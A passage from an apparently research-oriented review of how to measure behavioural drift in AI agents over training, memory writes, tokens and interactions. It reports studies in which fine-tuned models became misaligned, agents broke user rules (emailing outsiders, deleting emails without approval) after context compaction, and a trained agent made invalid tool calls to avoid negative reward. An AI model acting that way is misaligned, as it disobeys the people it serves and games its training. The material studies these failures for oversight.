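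Repetition did not worsen forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before. Matching update counts can therefore be good enough for one measure of drift and useless for another. The effect of repetition also varies with the setting. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that its models could be trained on 64 repetitions before overfitting, while on the customer datasets of O'Neill and colleagues, validation loss worsened after about two passes and general instruction-following declined. If a laboratory repeats one week of user data until the update count matches a month in deployment, it is assuming that repetition is harmless for the behaviour it measures.

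The order of the training data also matters. In the replay experiments, introducing the new material early in training, or mixing generic text back in later, significantly reduced forgetting. The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the model's starting point. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same fine-tuning on insecure code to copies of a model saved at different stages of its original training. Some copies became more misaligned and others became slightly safer.

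Online training adds a complication, because each update changes the data for the next one. Cursor trains *on-policy*, meaning on outputs of the version it is currently training. Jain explains that the method's gradient estimate is valid only for such outputs, and after an update the old ones belong to the previous version. The Composer post gives an example of how this can go wrong. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent had made an invalid tool call, so the agent avoided a negative reward when it made an invalid call on a task it was likely to fail. Training made such calls more common, which would have removed more of the hard tasks from the training data.

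This makes a deployment of this kind hard to replay. A laboratory could feed Cursor's recorded sessions to its own copy of the agent, but once the copy's weights differ from the original's, it is learning from another model's behaviour. Simulated users would supply fresh responses, but would introduce what Jackson and colleagues call unavoidable modelling error. The number of updates per round of data collection also matters. More updates per round make the data more off-policy, and in their view this raises the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps. Five hundred updates over a hundred rounds are therefore not the same treatment as five hundred over five rounds.

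### Abrupt changes

A sudden jump in behaviour seems ideal for choosing a time axis. If the deployed agent jumps after 80 updates and the laboratory agent after 8, their update axes don't line up. Such jumps can occur in *emergent misalignment*, where fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 5,400 examples of insecure code, in 43 updates of 128 examples each. They saved copies during training and compared each one with a copy trained on secure code. For the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference in alignment score stayed near zero until update 8 and then grew sharply. By that point the model had learnt at least 93% of the coding task.

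The update at which the last safe copy appears can vary with the seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Each model was trained twice with different seeds, and Qwen3-235B's last safe copy came at update 24 with one seed and at update 12 with the other. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both seeds. A twofold difference between laboratory and deployment could therefore be due to chance, and a deployed agent has only one history to judge from. The learning rate also mattered. When Schreiber and Goldstein cut it to 3% of the default for GPT-4o, the gap in alignment score shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56, although the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task.

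Some researchers doubt that there is a reliable jump. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also induced misalignment by narrow fine-tuning, but found that the effect was highly sensitive to superficial properties of the training data and that no repeatable shift in the model's internal representations predicted its onset. The training method can also affect the shape of the curve. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), the misalignment rate of a Llama model under ordinary fine-tuning rose only from 31.9% to 33.5% over three passes through the data. When the model instead learnt from a misaligned teacher's guidance on its own outputs, the rate rose from 34.8% to 42.2%.

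Training loss may be a steadier axis than gradient updates. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice under several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. They looked for pairs of runs in which the run with lower training loss had the better alignment score. The differences in alignment between these runs shrank as they evaluated on more questions, which suggests that misalignment depended mainly on how well the model had learnt the bad advice, whatever the schedule. But in some of their other runs, the loss fell quickly and then levelled off. An axis based on loss would barely advance after that, and in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs misalignment began at roughly the point where the loss levelled off.

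### Distance from the starting model

If the amount of training is so hard to count, one could measure how far training has moved the model. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the original model π₀ and the trained model π:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = average over prompts x of Σ_y π₀(y|x) · ln[ π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with y. Suppose the original model answers "yes" to some prompt with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1, and training changes these to 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9·ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1·ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The divergence is zero if the probabilities don't change.

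Shenfeld and colleagues tested how well this distance predicts forgetting. In a small experiment, they trained a network on images of digits and clothing, then trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones and checked how much it forgot about clothing. Some runs used reinforcement learning and others used *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. When they plotted forgetting against the KL divergence on the new task, the results for both methods fell on one curve, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the weight change explained between 34% and 58%, depending on how they measured it.

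The researchers also worked out which labels would solve the new task with the smallest possible divergence. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because they changed the divergence deliberately and forgetting changed with it.

In language models with 3 billion parameters, the fit was looser, at 71%, and other studies found weaker links. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and the loss of other abilities, and in some cases a larger divergence went with less forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a model trained by reinforcement learning diverged more than the supervised one but retained more of its earlier skills. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), a small study that used a different distance,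 found that two training methods moved a model almost equally far, by 0.01093 and 0.01092, but one kept 83% of the model's earlier performance and the other 95%.

Using KL divergence as the time axis is also objectionable in principle. It compares what two models output, so the plot comes close to showing the drift score against itself, which would make any two curves agree. Suppose a deployed agent needs 600 updates to reach a divergence of 0.2, a laboratory copy needs 60, and both have by then lost five points on some older skill. The curves meet at that point on the KL axis, even though the laboratory agent changed ten times as fast per update. The plot would not show how much exposure the deployed agent can take before it loses five points. Like the drift score, the divergence can also fall, for instance when later training brings the model back towards its starting point.

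The circularity is only partial. Shenfeld and colleagues measured KL divergence on the new task and forgetting on old ones, so the arithmetic did not force the points onto a single curve. The axis is also useful as a diagnostic because a plot of drift against KL divergence does not involve time. Each point is a pair of numbers from one saved copy of the model, and it stays in the same place whichever time axis the researcher chooses.

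If the laboratory and deployment curves differ when plotted against updates but coincide when plotted against divergence, the two agents probably drifted at different paces. The researcher can look for the cause in the learning rate, the batch size or the repetition of data. If the curves also differ when plotted against divergence, by more than repeated runs differ from each other, the two agents have lost different amounts of skill at the same distance from the start, and rescaling the time axis cannot remove that gap. The laboratory has then trained its agent in a different direction, probably through different data or a different training method.

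To run this check, a researcher needs the probabilities that both models assign to their answers on the same prompts. Cursor could compute them for every version of Composer it has kept, but people outside the company see only the answers.

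## Memory writes as the axis

For agents with frozen weights, memory is the first place to look for a cause of drift, which makes the number of memory writes a natural candidate for the time axis. However, this count treats very different operations as equal, and a write affects behaviour only once a later request brings its result into the model's context.

### From a write to a changed answer

Zhu and colleagues built AgingBench to test how well agents with memory keep performing over many sessions. In one example, a simulated user has a budget app called PennyTrack and mentions in session 7 that it works with ZephyrBank. Much later, the user talks about CoinWatch, a finance tracker that belongs to someone called Alex and works with StarlingBank. After 50 sessions, the researchers ask the model which bank the user's budget app works with. With six of the seven memory systems compared, the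 model answered StarlingBank instead of ZephyrBank.

The six systems failed at different steps. Mem0, in which a model extracts short facts from the conversation, held 373 items by then but had never recorded a connection between PennyTrack and ZephyrBank. Summarize rewrites its whole memory after every session, and ZephyrBank was no longer in the text. Naive RAG stores every exchange word for word and searches this archive when the model needs something, so it had lost nothing. But its search returned the remarks about both banks without the one that identifies CoinWatch as Alex's.

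To find the step that failed, Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions under three conditions. A₁ is the unmodified agent's accuracy. A₂ is its accuracy when a perfect search gives the model every relevant item in the agent's own memory. A₃ is its accuracy when the model gets the relevant passages of the original conversations instead.

retrieval error = A₂ − A₁

writing error = A₃ − A₂

remaining error = 1 − A₃

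With invented accuracies of 0.60, 0.85 and 0.98, the agent loses 25 points to poor searches and 13 to poor writing. It loses the last 2 because the model gets some answers wrong even with the right evidence.

Retrieval errors complicate the use of a write clock because writes to other entries can cause them. A search that easily found an entry at session 10 may miss it at session 50, even though the entry hasn't changed, because similar entries from the forty sessions in between now compete with it.

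### Additions, revisions and rewrites

An *addition* creates a new entry and leaves the others unchanged. It can harm them only indirectly, by competing with them in a search.

A *revision* changes something the memory already records, such as a customer's address. Some systems overwrite the old value, while others store the new one beside it, so the model has to infer which is current.

In a *whole-memory rewrite*, a model reads the entire memory and produces a new version, so each rewrite could lose or distort any fact. *What to Keep, What to Forget*, a 2026 analysis of memory compaction, notes that the model decides what is worth keeping and that its mistakes stay in the memory permanently.

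A total count of memory writes doesn't show what kinds of writes an agent made. The invented office agent makes 20 writes a day, eight during conversations and twelve in its nightly compaction. Suppose a laboratory copy skips the compaction but saves 20 new notes a day. After 30 days both agents have made 600 writes, but the deployed agent has gone through 30 compactions and the laboratory agent none. If compaction causes the drift, the two agents' drift curves will differ widely at 600 writes.

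### How AgingBench measures the effect of writes

A program generates the histories for AgingBench. It takes ordinary conversations on a theme, such as shopping or planning a software project, and plants facts in the first eight sessions. Later sessions contain competitors for each fact, such as the library card numbers of the user's relatives. The program also plants attributes that change repeatedly and *controls* that never change. The test questions about both have the same form. The main experiment uses 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens, with 18 histories for most combinations of memory system and model.

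After each session, the memory system updates its memory in its own way. At ten checkpoints between sessions 8 and 50, a model answers questions from the memory, and a program compares its answers with a key. Zhu and colleagues then measure four kinds of loss:

- *Compression* is the share of planted facts no longer in the memory at session 50.
- *Interference* is the fall in accuracy since session 8 on facts that are still there.
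- *Revision* is the share of changing attributes for which the model gives a value other than the current one.
- *Maintenance* is the extra share of facts lost when the researchers replace the model that writes the memory at session 30, compared with a run in which they don't.

The table gives the losses for all ten memory systems when the model gpt-6-luna both writes the memory and answers the questions. In the maintenance test, the older gpt-4o-mini takes over the writing. An exchange is one user message with its reply.

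| Memory system | What one write covers | Compression | Interference | Revision | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG | exchange | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.54 | no writing model |
| HippoRAG 2 | exchange | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| A-Mem | single message | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.00 |
| MemoryOS | exchange | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| LightMem | exchange | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
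| SimpleMem | window of conversation | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Mem0 | exchange | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Self-managed | session | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Summarize | session | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Consolidating | session | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 | −0.01 |

Naive RAG only adds entries, so it lost no facts, but its accuracy on those facts still fell by 37 points as competing entries accumulated. Consolidating keeps the latest session word for word and folds everything older into a summary, and it lost 97% of the planted facts. It rarely gave an outdated value, partly because an attribute no longer in memory doesn't count as outdated. Comparisons between laboratory and deployment should therefore match the number of additions for a Naive RAG agent, particularly additions that resemble what the user will ask about, and the number of rewrites for a Consolidating agent.

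The model that writes the memory matters as much as the number of writes. In Self-managed memory, the model keeps a notebook and edits it after every session. After 50 sessions, the notebook had lost 76% of the facts when gpt-4o-mini edited it, compared with 9% for gpt-6-luna. A newer model isn't always safer, since Consolidating memories built by Haiku 4.5 lost an additional 64% of their stored facts when Claude Haiku 5.5 took over. A laboratory that uses a different summarising model to save money can therefore match the number of writes in deployment and still get a different drift curve.

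One planted fact shows how a rewriting system can lose something after copying it correctly many times. In session 4, a user mentions being loyal to a cosmetics brand. The Summarize system, with gpt-6-luna, still had the brand in its memory at session 30. By then the summary had grown from 340 words at session 8 to 1,255, and the line about the brand had moved from 40% of the way through the text to 93%. Summarize has a word limit, and if a new version exceeds it by more than a tenth, the model gets one more attempt before the program cuts off the end. In each of sessions 31 to 35 the program cut between 159 and 630 words, and by session 35 the brand was gone. A plot of this fact's retention against the number of rewrites is flat for about thirty rewrites and then drops to zero. Averaging such drops over many facts can make the loss look gradual.

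These results come from synthetic histories, and most of the questions ask for a name or a number. When Zhu and colleagues instead set tasks that required the fact without asking for it, such as writing an email to "my current nutritionist", accuracy was lower from the earliest sessions. The height and shape of a drift curve therefore depend on how the memory is tested as well as on the memory itself.

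### Changing only the number of revisions

In the 50-session experiment, the numbers of sessions, additions and revisions a system has processed all grow together. To separate them, Zhu and colleagues ran a second experiment with 200-session histories that differ only in how often three of the user's attributes change. Each attribute has 6, 10, 20 or 30 versions, spread evenly over the history. After session 200, gpt-6-luna had to name the current version and the previous one, and say how many there had been. It did this with Naive RAG and, for comparison, with the full history in context.

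| Versions | Current: Naive RAG | Current: full history | Previous: Naive RAG | Previous: full history | How many: Naive RAG | How many: full history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| 30 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The relevant count for explaining the fall from 0.97 to 0.32 is the number of revisions to the particular attribute. Session count cannot explain the fall, because all four results come from session 200 and would sit on one vertical line on a session axis. Total writes explain it little better. Going from 6 to 30 versions of three attributes adds 72 exchanges, or roughly one every three sessions, and accuracy on the controls, which the model looked up in the same memory, stayed between 0.96 and 1.00.

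The drop begins between 10 and 20 versions, and each search returns 10 items. Here is a rough model of what may be happening (it is an inference, not part of the paper). Suppose a search returns 10 of an attribute's v versions at random, and the model always recognises the newest of those it sees. For v above 10, the chance that the current version is among them is

10 / v

which gives 0.50 for 20 versions and 0.33 for 30. The observed accuracies are 0.53 and 0.32. To name the previous version, the model needs the two latest ones, with a probability of (10/20)·(9/19) = 0.24 for 20 versions and (10/30)·(9/29) = 0.10 for 30. The observed values are 0.21 and 0.08. To count the versions it needs all of them, which is impossible with one search, and it never got the count right.

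The model is too simple. Real searches are not random, and the agent may search up to five times per question. With 10 versions, the formula predicts perfect scores, but the agent named the right number only 46% of the time. Still, if the model is roughly right, revisions alone are not enough as an axis either. An agent whose search returned 20 items would stay accurate until about 20 versions, and its curve would lie to the right of the first agent's. The curves would coincide only if the researcher divided the number of revisions by the number of items a search returns.

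When the model had the full history, its accuracy on questions about the current version stayed at 0.83 or above, which confirms that most of Naive RAG's errors came from retrieval. Its accuracy at counting the versions fell from 0.92 to 0.06 even with the full history, so retrieving more would not fix the counting errors.

The experiment does not show whether reciprocity holds, meaning that only the number of revisions matters and not their pace, because the two rise together. Every history has 200 sessions, so an attribute with 30 versions gets a new one about every seven sessions, and an attribute with 10 versions gets one every twenty. The 30-version history could be used to separate the two effects. An attribute in it reaches its tenth version around session 67, and if only the number matters, accuracy at that point should be about 0.96, as it is after 10 versions and 200 sessions. Zhu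 and colleagues archived the memory at every checkpoint, so this comparison would not require new histories.

### Equal interactions, unequal writes

The second column of the AgingBench table matters when two agents use different memory software. In a hypothetical example, three agents have the same 30 sessions, each with six exchanges, or twelve messages. A-Mem writes a note for every message, so it makes at least 360 writes. Mem0 updates its memory after every exchange, for a total of 180 updates, and Summarize updates after every session, for a total of 30.

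The ratio can change even when both sides run the same software. If the laboratory's simulated user packs each session into three long exchanges, A-Mem's write count halves to 180 while Summarize's stays at 30.

Researchers also have to decide whether to count updates or the operations within them. In one AgingBench history, a single update of a Self-managed notebook deleted 86 notes and left five, which counts as one update but at least 86 operations. Counting updates makes this deletion look like any other evening's update, while counting operations makes it look like weeks of normal use. A log that records every operation, its type and the update it belongs to allows either count.

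In MemoryOS, searching the memory also changes its state, so Zhu and colleagues had to probe a copy. In such a system, the number of questions a user asks affects the memory even if nothing new comes up.

### Rules that vanish from summaries

Losing a rule from memory can change what an agent is willing to do, whereas losing a fact leads to a wrong answer. Most of the evidence comes from compaction of the conversation within one long task, which is the same operation as a whole-memory rewrite but happens within hours rather than months.

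Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave agents a rule such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed it with a stretch of ordinary work, and then made a request that would break the rule. Across seven models, no agent broke a rule that was still in view. After one compaction of the context into a summary, agents broke the rule in 30% of cases. A second model checked whether the rule had survived in summaries from five of the models, including some from runs with text designed to crowd it out. The violation rate was zero when the rule had survived and 38% when it had not.

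Chen also edited summaries directly, which is stronger evidence than that correlation. GLM-5.1 committed no violations when given an uncompressed conversation of 5,900 tokens, so length alone was not the problem. Its violation rate was 60% with a summary that omitted the rule and zero when the rule was put back into the same summary. In another test, GLM-5.1 violated rules in 7% of cases when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

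Repetition makes things worse. Over four rounds of compaction, Chen's violation rate rose from 0% to 78%. But the same number of rounds can do very different amounts of damage:

- *Length of the summary.* As the limit tightened from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%.
- *Type of rule.* Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules but by only 6 for rules such as not leaking secrets, which models often follow without being told.
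- *Place of the rule.* A rule in the system message, which the software left out of the compaction, did not decay at all. As a standing instruction from the user, the same rule decayed by 50 points.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports a similar experiment with an agent that was cleaning up an inbox and needed the user's approval before deleting anything. The agent deleted emails without approval in none of 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 afterwards. In 28 of those 30, the rule was missing from the summary. The agent still broke the rule in 13 sessions when the user restated it, so restating a rule doesn't always restore behaviour as completely as it did for Chen.

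Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tracked the loss over more rounds of compaction. Their agents had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules against cheating. On average, the summary was missing about one of the three rules after the first compaction and about two after the tenth.

The first compaction removed about a third of the rules, but each later one removed an average of only about 7% of what remained, so about a third were left after ten. If every compaction had removed a third of the remaining rules, fewer than 2% would have been left. Only long runs reach a tenth compaction, so some of the difference may come from comparing different runs. On this evidence, a laboratory that compacts once and extrapolates from that loss would greatly overestimate the loss in a long deployment.

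Salle and colleagues also varied the rate of compaction by changing how many tokens an agent could accumulate before it had to summarise. With a threshold of 160,000 tokens, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run on average, and with 380,000 they compacted at most about twice. The task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, but GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on reproducing research papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards. Salle and colleagues attribute the stable scores to the agent's ability to reread its own files, whereas the rules exist only in the conversation. In real coding sessions, too, summaries dropped instructions about how to work far more often than descriptions of what to build. So for the same agent, the number of compactions may be a useful axis for comparing obedience to rules, even if it is irrelevant to task scores.

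### Preferences that leak into tool calls

Compaction changes behaviour by removing text, but adding text can change it too. The study of tool calls by Dabas and colleagues, in which biased memories degraded an agent's settings, comes close to directly testing whether the number of memories or their content matters. Each scenario has two sets of five or six memories, matched in format, length and level of detail. One set is neutral. The other suggests a trait such as impatience through details like the user's habit of skimming novels, which should not affect how thoroughly the agent validates a product catalogue. Both sets have about the same number of entries, so the number cannot explain why the biased memories caused several times as many bad settings.

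Dabas and colleagues then varied the share of biased memories from none to all, and a small share produced nearly the full effect. Drift plotted against biased entries would therefore jump early and then flatten, but if it were plotted against all writes, the jump could come anywhere. If one agent stores the critical preference at its 40th write and another at its 400th, their curves will differ for 360 writes even though the same event caused the drift in both.

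The researchers refined the scenarios to produce as much drift as possible, so the scenarios are extreme. Some of the effect came from shared vocabulary, such as "quick" in both a memory and the tool's options. When they removed this overlap by swapping memories between scenarios, 85% of the effect remained for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% for GPT-5.4.

Writing to memory can add to the problem. When Mem0, MemPalace and SimpleMem stored preferences from simulated conversations, they often dropped the personal context and kept a general instruction. A remark about novels can thus become a standing preference for speed, and the model no longer has the information that the remark was unrelated to work.

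### Number or content

A single memory rewrite can lose most of the stored information or almost none, depending on the content. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), a model compressed 2,000 facts about drugs to about a thirty-seventh of their length and lost 12 of the 20 facts the researchers then asked about. In *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of data-analysis agents, most models kept 92–100% of their computed values after every rewrite of their working memory.

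The number of writes can still be a good clock if their effects average out. Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations*, provide a way to check. They restored an agent to the moment of a compaction and let it finish its task several times with the original text and several times with the summary, without compressing anything further. The difference in success rates is the harm H done by that one compaction. They prove that the total effect of compaction on success is the expected sum of these harms:

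loss of success = E[H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₙ]

If each compaction adds an average loss of h, regardless of when it occurs, the expected loss after n compactions is n·h, and plotting loss against the number of compactions gives a straight line. The laboratory and deployment lines coincide if h is the same in both. The earlier results suggest that h can vary with factors such as the summarising model, the length limit and the kind of information being summarised.

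A reliable average requires many agents, however. Min and colleagues tested 197 compactions in this way, with nine continuations from each version of the text. Most of them (151) made the remaining work longer, usually by a few steps. Only 11 lowered the success rate by more than 50 percentage points. If such severe compactions occur independently at that rate, an agent that goes through ten compactions has a 56% chance of avoiding a severe one. Two identical agents with the same number of compactions could therefore easily have very different histories, one with a sudden collapse and the other without. Someone comparing one laboratory run with one deployed agent could mistake this luck for a fault in the laboratory experiment or the time axis.

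Compaction can change an agent's behaviour even when the agent could recover everything, so counting only the rules and facts that a rewrite loses would miss some of its effects. Chen's results support such a count for rules, since violations depended on whether the rule was still there. But Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, used simulated apps in which an agent can look up any earlier result again. They sampled its next action many times from the same point and measured how far the choices differed from those it made with the full history, on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1. The difference was 0.149 when the agent had an older summary plus the recent events word for word, 0.233 when a new summary covered those events, and 0.289 when they were missing altogether. These are effects on the very next action, and they may fade.

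## Interactions and tokens as the axis

An agent can drift between two memory writes. Before each response, the model reads its *context*, which holds the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its tools. The context grows with every message, so hours of work can change the agent's behaviour without a new memory write. The interaction and token counts both rise during that time, but they track different causes of drift.

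Each interaction is an occasion for feedback or choice. A user who replies can praise the agent, correct it or press for something it just refused. The agent's actions stay in the context, and the model may imitate them later. If drift comes from such occasions, message length shouldn't matter much.

Tokens measure the volume of text. As the context fills, the original instructions become a smaller part of what the model reads. When the text reaches a set size, many agents compact it into a summary, which may omit a rule the agent had been following. One log file of 50,000 tokens moves an agent as far toward its next compaction as 200 exchanges of 250 tokens each.

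The token clock counts all text since the agent's first day. The amount of text in the context can't serve as a clock because it falls with every compaction and every new session. If an agent's behaviour depends on how full its context is, its drift curve on the token axis will have a sawtooth shape. Researchers can then compare laboratory and deployment drift only if they probe both agents at the same point within a session.

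### Turns, steps and sessions

"Interaction" can mean a user turn, an agent step or a whole session. Ding and colleagues report both turns and steps for their main coding session and for two other sessions they used as checks.

| Session | User turns | Agent steps | Steps per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main session, coding | 1,242 | 9,643 | 7.8 |
| Writing a manuscript | 445 | 3,746 | 8.4 |
| Document work without coding | 458 | 4,918 | 10.7 |

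The document session is 3% longer than the manuscript session in user turns and 31% longer in agent steps. The definition of a step also varies. Ding and colleagues count every message from the user or the assistant as a step. If the 9,643 steps of the main session include its 1,242 user turns, the agent took only 8,401 steps, or 6.8 per turn.

A laboratory with simulated users can easily have a very different ratio of steps to user turns. Suppose its simulated user gives small, precise instructions that take three steps each (an invented figure). After 1,242 user turns, the laboratory agent has taken 3,726 steps, 39% as many as the deployed agent. If the agent drifts by imitating its own earlier actions, the laboratory curve will be too low when plotted against user turns. If it drifts because users keep pressing it, user turns are the right axis, and plotting against steps will make the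 laboratory agent seem to drift 2.6 times too fast.

Steps don't convert to tokens at a fixed rate either, even within one session. The first five compactions in the main session came at about steps 1,338, 2,229, 4,694, 6,216 and 7,724, so the gaps between them ranged from about 891 to 2,465 steps. Assuming the software compacted at the same size each time, the agent used nearly three times as many tokens per step in the shortest gap as in the longest.

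Sessions vary the most in length, from 28 to 2,484 user turns in the full collection. A session count is still the natural choice for anything that happens once per session, such as emptying the context or rewriting a memory at the end of the day.

### What counts as a token

Each family of models has its own *tokeniser*, the program that splits text into tokens. A transcript of 30,000 characters might come to 7,500 tokens for one model and 10,000 for another (again invented figures). After reading the same text, the second agent would be a third further along the token axis than the first. A fixed conversion factor only partly helps, because the ratio also depends on the text. Code, tables and many languages other than English often take more tokens per character than English prose.

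Hidden reasoning is harder to correct for. Many models write intermediate reasoning before they answer, but users often don't see it, and a log of the visible conversation leaves these tokens out. Whether they belong on the axis depends on what the agent's software does with the reasoning after each answer. If the software keeps it, the reasoning fills the context like any other text. If the software removes it, the only part of the context through which the reasoning can influence later steps is the answer it led to.

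Ding and colleagues used GPT-5 as a second judge of the answers. On some answers, its hidden reasoning used up the output limit and cut off the verdict. This, together with a small sample, made Claude Haiku 4.5 appear to move in the opposite direction from what the first judge had found. With a higher limit and more answers, the two judges agreed.

There is also the question of how often to count the same text. An agent typically sends its whole context to the model at each step. Suppose ten steps each add 1,000 tokens. The agent has produced or received 10,000 tokens of text, but the model has processed

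1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000

tokens of input. With n steps of m tokens each, the total is m·n(n+1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A laboratory that splits the same work into twice as many steps, each half as long, would almost double this total without adding any text. Counting each token once, when it enters the context, avoids the problem.

Drift can also change how many tokens an agent uses per interaction. Ding and colleagues asked models for a single command with no introduction, once after a real coding session and once after meaningless filler. Claude Sonnet 4.6's median response was 6.8 times as long after the coding session as after the filler, and Haiku 4.5's was 2.3 times as long. If an agent becomes wordier as it drifts, each interaction covers more tokens, so its later drift looks slower on a token axis than on an interaction axis. Logging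 the agent's output separately from the text it receives would at least make this visible.

### Drift in 57 coding sessions

Ding and colleagues collected 57 long sessions from 29 donors' own work. Of these, 32 were recorded in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 25 in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. The sessions contain 12,210 user turns and 169 compactions in total.

At each measured step, the researchers put questions such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" to a disposable copy, or *fork*, of the session. They put the same questions to the same model after filler text with the same number of characters and the same pattern of turns. The judge's scores run from 0, for an answer that asserts a personal preference outright, to 3, for one in the cautious manner of an assistant. The *drift gap* at step t is

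Δ(t) = average over questions of (score after filler − score after real session)

In the main session, Haiku 4.5 averaged 2.23 after filler and 1.40 after the real text, a gap of 0.83. Of 23 models, 17 had a gap of at least 0.30. On factual questions such as 7 times 8, the gap was zero for 21 of the 22 models tested, so the shift seems specific to questions that invite a personal answer.

The researchers also looked closely at the start of the main session with four Claude models, using 25 prompts per point in each condition. The table shows the drift gap at six of the eight steps they measured.

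| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Most of these values have a margin of error of about ±0.4. Sonnet 4.6 changed between steps 5 and 25 and then stayed at about the same level up to step 1,500. Sonnet 4.5 had shifted by the first step, and Opus 4.1 hardly moved. The rest of the main session looked similar.

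Only the rising part of a curve helps in choosing between time axes, and here that part lasts at most 25 steps. Locating it precisely takes many answers per point. In an earlier trial with five answers per point, Haiku 4.5 seemed to have a gap of 0.60 at the first step, but with 25 answers the gap fell to 0.24, which chance could explain.

All 57 sessions were then used to test one model, Claude Sonnet 5, at ten evenly spaced positions per session and around each compaction. The gap was present at the first position and shrank slightly, by 0.041 points, between the first and last thirds of a session. Because the positions mark tenths of a session, the first comes after roughly three user turns in the shortest session and 250 in the longest. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how many interactions the shift needs, but it makes a steady build-up over hundreds of interactions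 unlikely for this measure.

Compaction changed the gap by −0.03 points on average (95% confidence interval −0.074 to 0.019). The average gap in these sessions was 0.165 points, and a complete reset would have lowered it by about that much. The interval excludes an average effect that large, but compaction could still have caused a partial reset of up to 45%. Ding and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat any change within 0.08 points as negligible, which is generous because 0.08 is about half the average gap.

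The size of the effect in Sonnet 5 is uncertain. Five judges from different model families gave estimates from −0.116 to 0.166, and their combined estimate was 0.037. A flat curve close to zero could mean that drift levels off early or that there is hardly any. Other models drifted more clearly. The open model Qwen3-32B had an average gap of 0.469 and drifted in every session, and Claude Opus 5 reached 1.20 in a smaller set of sessions.

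These results suggest that neither interactions nor tokens measure this kind of drift well once a session is under way. A laboratory run of 25 steps could produce about as much drift as a session of 9,643 steps. Over a month of use, the same early jump would then recur in each new session, and drift would not accumulate across sessions unless the agent's memory carried the change into the next one. This prediction about a month of use is an inference, since Ding and colleagues didn't follow any agent from one session to another.

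### Volume or content

The filler text separates the effect of content from the effect of length. If length alone caused the shift, the two scores would be equal.

In further comparisons, shuffling the text of a session, or replacing it with text from an unrelated one, changed the gap by less than 0.02 points. So the shift seems to need real working text, but the text doesn't have to be in order or come from the agent's own history. Such drift would not have the path dependence that makes memory drift so hard to match in the laboratory.

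The model normally read a fixed window of about 30,000 characters, so most checkpoints differed much more in content than in length. Ding and colleagues therefore repeated part of the experiment with the whole history in the context. The gap changed by 0.01 points from the beginning to the end of a session (interval −0.17 to 0.18). Adding more real text had no clear effect, though the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

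The drift gap subtracts whatever filler and real text have in common, so volume may still have an effect. For Sonnet 5, the gap was 0.200 points when measured against meaningless text and 0.684 when measured against an empty context. If the two figures rest on comparable answers, nearly half a point of the change comes from having any text in the context at all. That portion counts as drift if the baseline is a fresh chat, but not if the baseline is filler.

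A short insertion can change a model's behavior more than thousands of messages do. Ding and colleagues inserted one exchange of about 78 tokens that reminded the model it was an AI assistant without personal preferences and gave an example of a terse answer. Sonnet 5's average score rose from 1.54 to 2.91 out of 3 and was still close to the maximum about a hundred messages later. Exchanges of the same form with unrelated content raised it only to between 1.90 and 2.16.

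Two copies of a session, one with this reminder and one without, have nearly the same number of interactions and tokens but differ by 1.4 points. Logs used to compare drift curves should therefore record reminders and corrections as separate events. If users in deployment often restate what they want and simulated users never do, matching the number of turns or tokens won't make the two settings comparable.

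### Reading another model's history

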